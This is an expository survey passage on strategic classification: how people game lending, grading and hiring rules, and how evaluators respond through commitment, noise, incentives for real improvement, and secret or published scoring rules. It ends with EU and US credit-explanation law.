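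A permanent penalty on the weight can commit the lender to using the data less. If the lender adds λβ² to the squared error it minimises, retraining gives a weight of 1/(1 + λ + kβ²). In this example, the weight settles at exactly one third when λ is 1. Statisticians use the same penalty to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in small samples, and they relax it as data accumulate. Here the lender has to keep the penalty however much data it has, even though a higher weight will always look more accurate on that data. To choose λ, the lender must also know roughly how large k is. For a similar reason, Björkegren and colleagues measured the costs of gaming in Kenya before choosing their weights.

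In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly. They also give conditions under which the error, after accounting for people's responses to the model, has no local minimum other than the global one, which makes this search much easier.

The optimal weight can also be above the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which an outcome has probability ½ + μX + εθX, where X is 1 or −1 and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33, so the optimal model reacts more strongly than the data justify. Predictions in this case are self-fulfilling, as when a bank predicts a default, charges a high interest rate, and so helps cause the default. A bolder prediction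 makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. A bank that cares only about accuracy would count that as a success, even though it is bad for borrowers.

Yes-or-no decisions cause a different problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out that the data can jump when a prediction crosses a threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever because no stable model exists, even though there is an optimal model, which predicts one half.

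### When applicants can hide evidence but not forge it

The case for commitment is much weaker when applicants can only choose which true evidence to show. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) prove in *Evidence Games* that, under certain conditions, an evaluator who commits to a policy in advance does no better than one who waits for the evidence and then makes the best decision.

In their example, a dean wants to pay each professor what they are worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Without commitment, professors with good news show it and earn 90, and everyone else says nothing. The dean pays the silent ones their average worth, 50.

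The dean can't do better by announcing salaries in advance. To make professors reveal bad news, the dean would have to pay at least as much for bad news as for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less, so paying them more than the silent ones makes the errors larger. Any salary for silence other than 50 is also worse. A small change in pay doesn't persuade anyone to reveal bad news, and the dean's average squared error rises from 150 at a salary of 50 to about 169 at 45 or 55.

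A harsher policy can bring out more evidence and still make the evaluator's estimates less accurate. In an earlier example, half of all applicants had a document that proved their probability of repaying, and those below 0.41 hid it. If the lender promised to treat silent applicants as having a probability of 0.35, those between 0.35 and 0.41 would show their documents. The lender was already treating these applicants as 0.41, which was nearly right, so the extra documents would improve its estimates very little. It would also treat applicants who have no document too harshly, and its average squared error would rise from 0.057 to 0.060.

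Both results depend on hiding evidence being free. Suppose instead that hiding bad news costs a professor the equivalent of 25 in pay, perhaps as a favour owed to a colleague who knows about it. The dean would pay silent professors 60 if nobody hid bad news, which would make hiding worthwhile, but only 50 if everybody hid it, which would not. Without commitment, 40 percent of those with bad news hide it, the dean pays silent professors 55, and the average squared error is 75. If the dean commits to paying them just under 55, nobody hides bad news and the error falls to about 12.5. The dean then knows that every silent professor is worth 60 but still pays less, just as Frankel and Kartik's lender does.

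So the key assumption is that an applicant's payoff depends only on the decision. By lowering the reward, the evaluator can make manipulation not worth the money or effort it takes, but this does not deter applicants from hiding evidence when hiding takes neither. Commitment would not help if forgery took neither, because everyone would submit the same perfect file and the evaluator would learn nothing from it.

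Hart and colleagues show that the result also requires all applicants to want the same thing. In another example, professors with bad news would like a salary near 50, because a very high one brings unwanted duties. The dean can then commit to paying 75 for silence. Professors with bad news prefer to reveal it and earn 30, while the silent ones, who are worth 60, are overpaid. When the two types are equally common, this halves the dean's average squared error compared with no commitment.

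Their theorem also assumes a slight preference for the truth. Professors who would earn the same by hiding evidence reveal everything, and the dean takes unexpected evidence at face value. Without such an assumption, these games can have other, less informative equilibria. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome in nearly all evidence games by instead excluding any equilibrium that a group of types could profitably abandon together. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) traces this line of research back to Glazer and Rubinstein (2004).

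Hart and colleagues apply the result to a defendant's right to remain silent. In the United States, a court may not hold silence against the defendant. In their model, the best policy is to update on silence exactly as Bayes' rule recommends, so they conclude that courts should be free to draw inferences from it. They consider only the accuracy of verdicts, and the right may serve other purposes.

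### Several features and a score in between

Lenders often see a credit score instead of the features behind it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that this can give a lender some of the benefits of commitment even if the lender can't commit to anything itself. In the model, a separate company sets the scoring formula, and the lender makes the best decision it can after seeing only the score.

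The company gives less weight to features that some people can game much more easily than others. The score as a whole must still be right on average, or the lender would correct for the bias, so the company gives extra weight to other features. A lender that saw every feature would want to undo these changes, but it can't do so from the score alone.

Ball works with an example of two features that are equally good measures of quality when nobody games them. The standard deviation of gaming ability is 1 for the first and, in one version, 2 for the second. If quality has a variance of 1, Ball's formulas give these results:

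| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to its decisions | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Without gaming, the error would be 0.333, so even full commitment recovers only about 5 percent of the accuracy lost to gaming. The first row already includes most of the adjustment, because an ordinary regression on gamed data also gives less weight to the second feature. With only one feature, a linear score reveals that feature completely, and the company can't improve on what the lender would do on its own.

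### Approving some people who fail the test

Perez-Richet and Skreta study yes-or-no decisions in which the evaluator commits to a test and applicants can secretly falsify its inputs at a cost. The best test sets a stricter standard than the evaluator needs, like the raised threshold of 0.7 in the earlier example. Some qualified applicants falsify to meet it, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call *productive falsification*. The test also gives unqualified applicants some chance of approval, so they have less reason to falsify.

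The savings example shows how this second part works. In it, 80 of the 800 good applicants and 140 of the 200 bad ones lack the required savings. A good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $3,000. Approval is worth $2,000 to a bad applicant, a forged statement costs $1,500, and good applicants don't forge. If the lender approves only people with statements, all 140 bad applicants without savings forge one, and the lender earns $120,000. If it also approves slightly more than a quarter of the people without statements, chosen at random, forging raises a bad applicant's expected gain by less than $1,500, so nobody forges. The lender then earns about $455,000.

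But only 36 percent of the applicants without statements will repay, and the lender loses about $1,545 on average for each one it approves. Once applicants have submitted honest files, the lender would be better off rejecting everyone without a statement. If applicants expect that, they will forge again.

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, find a similar temptation when an employer tests a worker over time. An employer who can commit uses the same test throughout probation, even when almost certain whether the worker is good. Without commitment, the employer usually uses tests that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to firing.

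### Adding noise on purpose

Random decisions have the same weakness. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that the most efficient rule, counting both accuracy and what qualified people spend on gaming, is often random and gives nobody a reason to game. But when nobody games, the evaluator can see who is qualified and would rather use a sharp threshold. In the earlier example, where the threshold was drawn between 0.4 and 0.6, everyone left their feature alone. An evaluator who noticed this could accept only those at 0.5 or above and make no mistakes, but the next applicants would expect the sharp threshold and start gaming.

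Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the evidence itself noisier, so that the evaluator never receives details it may find hard to ignore. A credit bureau could, for example, report balances only in broad bands. Braverman and Garg construct cases in which noise makes an evaluator with a fixed threshold more accurate, and others in which it also removes a difference in accuracy between groups that differ in how easily they can game the score.

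Noise doesn't help in every model. In Frankel and Kartik's example with k = 1, adding noise with a variance of 0.35 to the feature lowers the fixed-point weight from 0.68 to 0.59, the same as under commitment. But the loss rises from 0.318 to 0.41, because the noise destroys more information than the reduction in gaming saves. Ball likewise finds that random linear scores do no better than fixed ones. Braverman and Garg do find gains from noise, but for yes-or-no decisions, where a sharp threshold gives people just below it a strong reason to game.

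*Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) proposes using noise to catch p-hacking, a form of selection in which a researcher tries many statistical models on a dataset and reports one that seems to work. A statistical agency would add noise to the data before publishing it, creating false patterns that act as bait. Researchers who search without a theory often pick up these patterns, which are absent from the original data. Those who start with a well-founded hypothesis test only that one and are barely affected. Too much noise would mislead them as well, so the agency must balance the two effects. Agencies already add noise to protect privacy, which makes this proposal easier to adopt than a promise to ignore good evidence.

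### Who can commit when lenders compete

A lender that commits to underusing its data is vulnerable to competitors. It offers the earlier applicant, whose best estimate is $740 above the average limit, only $590 above average, so a rival can offer $740 and win the customer. Applicants with weak files would rather stay with the committed lender, because it treats them more generously than their files justify, so the lender would lose its best customers and keep its worst. Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret the fixed point as a prediction of what happens in a competitive market.

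Even if customers didn't switch, each lender would have less reason to hold back. Suppose applicants are equally likely to end up with any of n lenders, so that their gaming depends on the average weight. Each lender commits to the weight that minimises its own loss. With k = 1, the best weight solves

$$1-\beta=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\beta^3$$

A single lender chooses 0.59, two lenders choose 0.63 each, and ten choose 0.67. The loss per lender rises from 0.289 to 0.294 and then to 0.310, close to the 0.318 at the fixed point. Each lender bears the full loss from underusing its own data, but all of them benefit from the reduction in gaming. Braverman and Garg make the same point about colleges that might use random admissions.

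Retraining by several competitors doesn't solve this problem. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which competitors that all retrain at once converge to a stable equilibrium. But each model in that equilibrium is only the best response to the data that all the models together produce, so the competitors may all be less accurate than they could be.

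Evaluators without close competitors can commit more easily. A government can write an eligibility formula into law, and a dominant search engine can limit how much its rankings depend on text that website owners can easily change. Ball reports that the credit-scoring company FICO has about 90 percent of its market, but leaves open whether competing score providers could keep any of the benefit of committing.

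Frankel and Kartik's result suggests that a regulator could intervene in a market with many lenders. It might forbid lenders to see a feature that people game easily. A ban is simple to enforce, but if that feature is the only evidence, the loss in the example rises from 0.318 to 1.00. Limiting the weight lenders give the feature would keep most of the information and could lower the loss from 0.318 to 0.289, but the regulator would have to inspect each lender's model and check that no other feature was serving as a proxy for the restricted one.

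## Choosing rules that reward real improvement

A rule designed only to resist gaming can discourage useful effort. In the earlier example with a feature from 0 to 1, applicants could raise the feature by up to 0.2, and a threshold of 0.7 kept out everyone who started below 0.5. Suppose instead that raising the feature to 0.5 really makes a person qualified, as paying off debt might. A threshold of 0.5 then also makes no mistakes, because people who start at 0.3 or above become qualified by raising their feature to meet it. This leaves 70 percent of applicants qualified, compared with only 50 percent under the threshold of 0.7, because the only people who raise their feature to meet that threshold are already qualified.

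Some researchers therefore look for rules under which an applicant's best response is also a useful one, instead of trying to stop applicants from responding.

### Making study the best way to get a good grade

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and announces how it will turn them into a score.

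Their example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose a student has ten hours. Each hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, because knowledge helps with both. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points, but only to the test.

| Weight on test | Weight on homework | Grade from ten hours of study | Grade from ten hours of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
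| 80% | 20% | 20 | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 15 |

The student cheats under the first set of weights and studies under the second. The choice changes when the test counts for two thirds of the grade.

If the student can also copy homework from the internet, which adds 3 points an hour to the homework mark, studying is no longer the fastest way to raise either mark. It is still the best use of time if the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade, because each hour of study raises both marks.

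If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, no weights will work. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. Write α with subscripts j and i for what an hour of action j adds to feature i, and let y be a list of hours spent on each action. The least time that matches an hour of action j on every feature is

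$$\kappa_j=\min_{y\ge 0}\sum_k y_k\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_k\alpha_{ki}\,y_k\ge\alpha_{ji}\ \text{ for every feature } i$$

Some rule can make people put all their effort into action j exactly when κ is 1. In the last example κ is 0.8, so no rule can. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can achieve this, a weighted sum of the features can too. If each extra hour of effort adds less than the one before, this changes which weights work but not whether any do.

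The proof covers one person, or a group in which each action is equally easy for everyone. The result can fail when some people find an action easier than others do. Suppose one student gains 5 points an hour by cheating and 3 by copying, and another gains 3 by cheating and 5 by copying. The first will study only if the test counts for between 33 and 40 percent, and the second only if it counts for between 60 and 67 percent, so the teacher could get either one to study but not both with the same weights.

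Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study people who only want to pass and may not know the rule or how one feature affects another.

### Causes and correlates

The teacher knows that studying is useful. Lenders often don't know which of their features applicants could usefully change.

Suppose half of 1,000 past borrowers took a budgeting course, and 90 percent of them repaid, compared with 70 percent of the others. These figures could arise because the course teaches people to manage money, or because it teaches nothing but organised people like taking it. The lender then starts to reward the course, and everyone takes it. If the course teaches people to manage money, the overall repayment rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, and a borrower with a certificate still has a 90 percent chance of repaying. If it teaches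 nothing, the rate stays at 80 percent, and the lender can no longer use the certificate to identify organised borrowers, because disorganised ones have it too.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this difference to define improvement. For a rule f and an outcome Y, such as repayment, it is

$$I(f)=E[Y\text{ after people respond to } f]-E[Y\text{ before}]$$

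This is 0.10 if the course teaches and 0 if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. It's hard to tell by intuition which a rule will encourage. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding workers for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, though it sounds as if it would.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules for improvement can also find out what causes what. Suppose two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but nobody knows which one causes the other. We can ask the designer for a rule that raises B among people who can change A freely but can't change anything else. If A causes B, the designer will find such a rule. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the designer will report that no such rule exists. Asking one such question for each link reveals the direction of every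 arrow in the causal graph, which past data alone generally can't do.

The proof assumes that for every cause there is some change that raises its effect on average. It doesn't show that good rules are impossible to find. A lender could offer the course to randomly chosen borrowers and see whether they repay more often. But it can't learn whether the course helps by collecting more files of the kind it already has.

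A rule can produce real improvement even if it rewards things that don't cause the outcome. An exam mark doesn't cause ability, but rewarding it can make students learn if learning is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule that uses only a symptom of the outcome produces improvement, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone. The designer therefore needs to know how hard different changes are for people, as well as what causes the outcome.

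### What it costs to ignore the correlates

A common objection to using only causal features is that it discards useful predictors. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out when this matters. In their model, the outcome depends on causal features and a hidden factor. Other features predict the outcome only because the same hidden factor affects them. In their lending example, income helps cause repayment, while education may predict repayment only because social background affects both.

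Suppose borrowers with family support repay if they earn at least $2,000 a month, and those without it repay if they earn at least $3,000. Between these figures, income alone doesn't determine who will repay. The lender requires $3,000, and applicants are willing to raise their income by up to $1,000 to get the loan. Everyone who starts at $2,000 or more reaches the threshold and repays, and the lender rightly refuses everyone who starts below $2,000. If applicants were willing to raise their income by $1,500, more people would qualify and the lender would still make no mistakes. With pure gaming, by contrast, a threshold that is right for one level of effort lets in unqualified people when applicants try harder.

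Góis and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind exists whenever every doubtful applicant can, with enough effort, reach a point where the hidden factor no longer matters. If applicants in the example were willing to raise their income by at most $500, the lender would wrongly refuse those with family support who earn between $2,000 and $2,500.

When chance also affects the outcome, no rule can predict perfectly, but the causal rule's extra error is still limited. If the hidden factor has only two possible values, ignoring the correlates adds at most 0.69 per applicant to the error, measured in cross-entropy. A model that relies on correlates has no such limit after people change them. If it gives a 99.9 percent chance of repayment to someone who then defaults, its error for that person is 6.9. The causal rule may well predict worse while few people game the model, but it protects the lender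 if many start to.

This guarantee assumes that the hidden factor doesn't affect the causal features, which is doubtful for income. If family background also raises earnings, the effect of income estimated from old data will include part of the effect of background, and the lender will overestimate how much a pay rise helps.

A stricter rule may also benefit applicants if being wrongly accepted hurts them. Suppose approval is worth $2,000, and a stricter rule leads 10 percent of applicants to improve instead of gaming the score. It also shuts out 5 percent who would have defaulted and 2 percent who would have repaid, and it costs applicants an extra $60 each on average. By the formula of Góis and colleagues, applicants are better off on average if a default costs them more than about $1,330. Applicants who care only about getting the loan are worse off.

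### When the lender doesn't know the causes

Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the chance of repayment rises with a weighted sum of the features, and that people who change their features take on the repayment rate of past borrowers who had the new ones. This lets them avoid sorting features into causes and correlates. The second assumption would be right for the budgeting course if the course teaches something, but not otherwise.

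They proved that, with a single feature, the most accurate threshold lies between the threshold for applicants who never respond and the threshold for applicants who only game. They also developed a learning method for several features and tested it on existing datasets with simulated responses. The results on a dataset of US incomes were as follows.

| What the rule allows for | People who responded | Of these, improved | Error |
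|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Gaming only | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

On another dataset, though, the rule that allowed only for gaming had a slightly lower error, 15.5 percent against 15.8. The simulation also drew people's new outcomes from the assumed relation, so it can't show whether real borrowers would improve in this way.

A lender that can't estimate how outcomes respond can take the cautious option of using the linear rule that would be best if all the changes were gaming. Under the same assumptions, this rule is at least as accurate as one that ignores responses, even when the changes are real. But it encourages less improvement. In the table, it led to 725 improvements, fewer even than the rule that ignored responses.

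### Causes that applicants can fake

Rewarding a feature does good only if the feature causes the outcome and is hard to fake. Income may cause repayment, but a forged payslip changes only the number the lender sees. In the example, everyone with an income between $2,000 and $3,000 could forge one, and those without family support would then default.

When cheating on the test and copying homework each added 5 points an hour, the teacher could not get the student to study. If supervision cuts what cheating adds to 2.5 points an hour, studying is the student's best choice whenever the test counts for between 60 and 80 percent of the grade. The teacher doesn't have to supervise the homework as well, but does have to give more weight to the test, which is now harder to fake.

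### Several selection stages in a row

Repeated tests can favour real effort even when faking is easier at each one. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, consider a series of levels with rising rewards. At each stage a person moves up, stays or drops back. Faking helps only at the stage where it is done, while part of what a person has learned carries over to the next.

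Suppose a professional certificate requires 10 points of skill every year. A point costs $300 to learn and $100 to fake, and people count next year's dollar as worth 95 cents today. Someone who fakes everything pays $1,000 a year, or $20,000 in total at today's value. If a tenth of the skill fades each year, someone who learns pays $3,000 at the start and $300 a year after that to relearn what faded, or $8,700 in total at today's value. If half of it fades each year, learning costs $31,500 and faking is cheaper.

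In general, write d for the value today of a dollar at the next stage and r for the share of skill that survives until then. Huang and colleagues prove that nobody will choose to improve if

$$(1-d\,r)\times\text{cost of improving}>\text{cost of gaming}$$

With a single test, improvement is already hopeless whenever it costs more than gaming, so the ladder helps in many more cases.

The thresholds still have to be right. If one is too high, keeping up with it takes more effort than the promotion is worth, and people fake or give up. If one is too low, people may also fake their way to a higher level when being there would teach them the skill, as a better job might. Huang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, people can reach any level through honest effort alone, given a suitable series of thresholds.

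Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, add uncertain test results and people who look only one stage ahead. They find that someone who never fakes can do better in the long run than someone who never improves, if the steps between levels are small. This fails if faking takes very little effort or the rewards are very large. In their main simulation, improving took about 7 percent more effort than faking, so the result is weak evidence about forgeries that take almost none. A little honest effort could also make the evaluator's decisions worse, because it helped people reach more levels where they could cheat.

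### Improvement under fairness constraints

How far people are from a threshold also affects how they try to reach it. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that improvement is harder than manipulation but usually raises the score further, and that improvement always makes a person qualified.

For example, suppose approval is worth $2,000. Manipulation costs $400 and raises a score by a random amount between 0 and 0.4, while improvement costs $600 and always raises it by at least 0.45. Someone 0.02 below the threshold will manipulate, because this works 95 percent of the time and yields an average of $1,500 after costs, compared with $1,400 for improvement. Someone 0.10 below will improve, because manipulation works only 75 percent of the time and yields an average of $1,100.

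A higher threshold can therefore lead people who would have gamed the score to improve instead. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that raises its threshold in anticipation of gaming also gets more improvement, provided that the cost of improving is low enough and further conditions on scores and costs hold.

Fairness constraints can discourage real improvement. A firm will often equalise acceptance rates by lowering the threshold for a disadvantaged group, and some members of that group who would have improved then manipulate or do nothing instead. In simulations based on US credit score statistics, this reduced improvement among African American applicants when the firm ignored how applicants would respond to the threshold. A firm that anticipated their responses could meet the same constraint with a much smaller cut in the threshold, because more of the group became qualified.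 The simulations assumed that neither group found it harder than the other to improve or manipulate, so they leave out the unequal gaming ability that Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan studied.

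## Keeping the scoring rule secret or publishing it

A scoring rule can steer applicants towards real improvement only if they know what it rewards. Many evaluators still keep their rules secret, because the same knowledge helps applicants raise their scores without improving.

In the earlier example with a feature from 0 to 1, people at 0.5 or above were qualified and gaming could raise the feature by up to 0.2. The evaluator therefore published a threshold of 0.7, which some qualified people could reach only by gaming. If nobody knows the threshold and so nobody games the feature, the evaluator can set the threshold at 0.5. Every decision is then correct and no applicant spends money or effort on gaming, so a threshold that stays secret is better than a published one.

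An evaluator can also change a secret rule when a trick for gaming it spreads. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes how Google stopped using a keyword tag in its web rankings after many website owners filled it with irrelevant terms.

But secret rules can leak. If 10 percent of applicants learn that the threshold is 0.5, the informed applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5 get in. They make up 2 percent of all applicants. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep them out, but the evaluator would then reject the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 who don't know the rule, and they make up 18 percent of all applicants.

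In the United States, "credit repair" companies charge a fee to add a customer as an authorised user on a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. The customer never gets a card, but the account's history enters their credit record. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* cites an estimate that adding one such account moves 28 percent of subprime borrowers and 35 percent of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit segment. The exact FICO formula is secret, but customers only need to know that an old account helps.

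Secrecy also hurts honest people, because a borrower who doesn't know which data lowered their score can't easily spot an error in the file or see what to improve. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that evaluators may cite gaming to hide a biased or careless model. They propose first disclosing facts that don't help people game the model, such as its error rate for each group. A lender that refused 5 percent of qualified people in one group and 20 percent in another would then have to justify the difference or disclose more.

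### When applicants have to guess

Applicants who can't see a rule may try to work it out from other people's results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study an evaluator that designs its rule for applicants who know it, but then keeps it secret. Write f for the rule, f̂ for the applicants' estimate of it, and err(f, g) for the share of wrong decisions when the evaluator uses f and applicants respond as if the rule were g. The *price of opacity* is

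$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f)$$

If it is positive, the evaluator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 but applicants believe it is 0.68. Everyone who starts between 0.48 and 0.68 raises the feature to 0.68, and those between 0.68 and 0.70 do nothing because they think they already pass. The evaluator rejects them all, including every qualified person who started below 0.7. The price of opacity is 20 percent of all applicants, although only 2 percent started between the believed and real thresholds. If applicants instead believe the threshold is 0.72, only the qualified people between 0.50 and 0.52 give up, and the price of opacity is 2 percent.

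Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes the *enlargement set*, E. They prove that the published rule would accept all of them and the secret rule rejects them all. Some of these rejections are correct, but only for unqualified people whom the published rule would have wrongly accepted. The secret rule therefore can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, which gives

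$$\text{price of opacity}\;\ge\;P(E)-2\,\text{err}(f,f)$$

Secrecy is thus certain to hurt the evaluator when the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error.

Secrecy can also make the evaluator's decisions more accurate. With a published threshold of 0.5, the evaluator accepts the unqualified people between 0.3 and 0.5. If the threshold is secret and applicants believe it is 0.48, these people stop short of 0.5 and every decision is correct. So the best secret threshold depends on what applicants believe, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows how applicants will respond to each secret rule can learn a good one.

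They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from the American lending platform Prosper. Each simulated applicant learned the rule from a sample of past decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 when they contained 4,096 decisions. With small samples, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified people whom the published rule would have approved.

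In another simulation, applicants learned from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan if she had left her file unaltered. But nearly all of her contacts had been unsuccessful, so she misjudged the rule, changed her file and lost the loan. People with few contacts had less to learn from. Podimata describes related research on how learning from peers can lead to unfair treatment of groups when some have better information than others.

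These simulations can't show how real borrowers respond to secrecy. In them, people counted as qualified if Prosper's own risk score was good, whether or not they repaid. In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, the robust rule that Björkegren and colleagues tested was less accurate when published than when secret.

Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when the evaluator changes the rule often. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the guaranteed upper limit on the evaluator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher if applicants give more weight to old rules. For γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. This limit is for the worst case, so actual mistakes may be far fewer.

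### Telling applicants part of the rule

An evaluator can also reveal partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who start with a prior over the possible rules. The evaluator announces a set of rules that must include the real one, and applicants update on the announcement using Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the real threshold in our example is 0.6, and applicants think that every value between 0.5 and 0.9 is equally likely.

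| Announcement | Who raises the feature | Wrong decisions, as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 10% (qualified people rejected) |
| "Between 0.55 and 0.70" | People between 0.5 and 0.7, to 0.7 | 0% |
| "Exactly 0.6" | People between 0.4 and 0.6, to 0.6 | 10% (unqualified people accepted) |

An applicant gives up half the value of acceptance to raise the feature by 0.1. Without an announcement, that increases the chance of acceptance by only 25 percentage points, so nobody does it, and the evaluator loses the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.6. Once applicants know the narrower range, a 0.1 increase within it adds 67 points. They then go to 0.7 if they would give up no more than acceptance is worth, which is true only for those who start at 0.5 or above.

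The evaluator could get the same result by using and publishing a threshold of 0.7. Applicants would put in the same effort, although under the vague announcement they work to reach 0.7 when 0.6 would have been enough.

Releasing partial information about the threshold can work better than publishing any threshold when unqualified applicants can reach even the highest one. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 2, those at 1.9 or above are qualified, and anyone can move up by as much as 1. Even a threshold of 2, the highest possible, lets in everyone above 1, so the best published rule is right for only 55 percent of applicants. But suppose applicants are 90 percent sure that the threshold is 1.8 and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is 2. If the evaluator uses 2 and doesn't correct them, unqualified people see no point in going beyond 1.8,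 while qualified people are close enough to 2 to move there and make sure of acceptance, so every decision is correct. This depends on applicants being badly mistaken, though, and people who made the effort to reach 1.8 and were turned away have good reason to warn others.

The best choice also depends on which mistakes matter most. Cohen and colleagues prove that when applicants can only game a single score and the threshold is no lower than the qualification level, publishing the exact threshold minimizes wrongful rejections. Keeping the threshold secret never causes more wrongful acceptances than publishing it. A lender that loses heavily on bad loans therefore has some reason to keep it secret, while a welfare agency that cares most about not turning away eligible people has reason to publish it.

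Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study evaluators that can announce several possible rules within limits set by a regulator. They assume that applicants are pessimistic and make an effort only if it guarantees acceptance under every announced rule. In one of their examples, a firm tells job candidates that the interview will test one of two topics. Suppose cramming for one topic costs a candidate $1,200 and the job is worth $2,000. A candidate who knows neither topic would cram if the firm named the topic, but stays away if it doesn't, because preparing for both costs $2,400. A candidate who already knows both topics needs no preparation.

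If the actual rule stays the same, listing more possible rules can raise but never lower the effort people need to guarantee acceptance. But Hikri and Rosenfeld find that an evaluator with more freedom to be vague may choose a different rule that requires less effort from qualified people. They conclude that a moderate amount of ambiguity usually works best.

In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to fairness constraints, such as a requirement to accept equal shares of two groups. They argue that advantaged applicants can exploit a published constraint, while hiding it leads the evaluator to reject more qualified people. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without saying which one applies. In their model, applicants who keep applying eventually work out the real one.

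### What lenders have to explain

The law limits how much an evaluator can hide. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, long kept its formula secret, and a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reconstruct it. The bureau's secrecy also came before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked for the factors and their weights. It added that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

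The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows automated decisions only under certain exceptions, and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the credit bureau could say it had decided nothing and the lender usually doesn't know how the score is calculated.

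In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what this right includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the assessor must explain, in terms she can understand, which of her data it used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. An assessor that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

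This reveals much less than publishing the rule would, since each person learns only about their own case. But people can learn more by combining explanations. Suppose a lender with a linear score writes to a rejected applicant that either €300 more monthly income or two more years with the same bank would have been enough. The applicant can work out that one year counts as much as €150 of monthly income, and people who compare letters could reconstruct much of the rule. The letter also helps someone who forges a payslip as much as someone who finds a better-paid job.

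In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires less detail. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It can't just say that the score was too low. But under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough as a stated reason.

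Regulation B also helped create the trade in authorised-user accounts. It requires lenders to consider accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse. Credit records don't show which authorised users are spouses, so scoring models have traditionally counted every authorised-user account as the applicant's own.

### SCHUFA's published score

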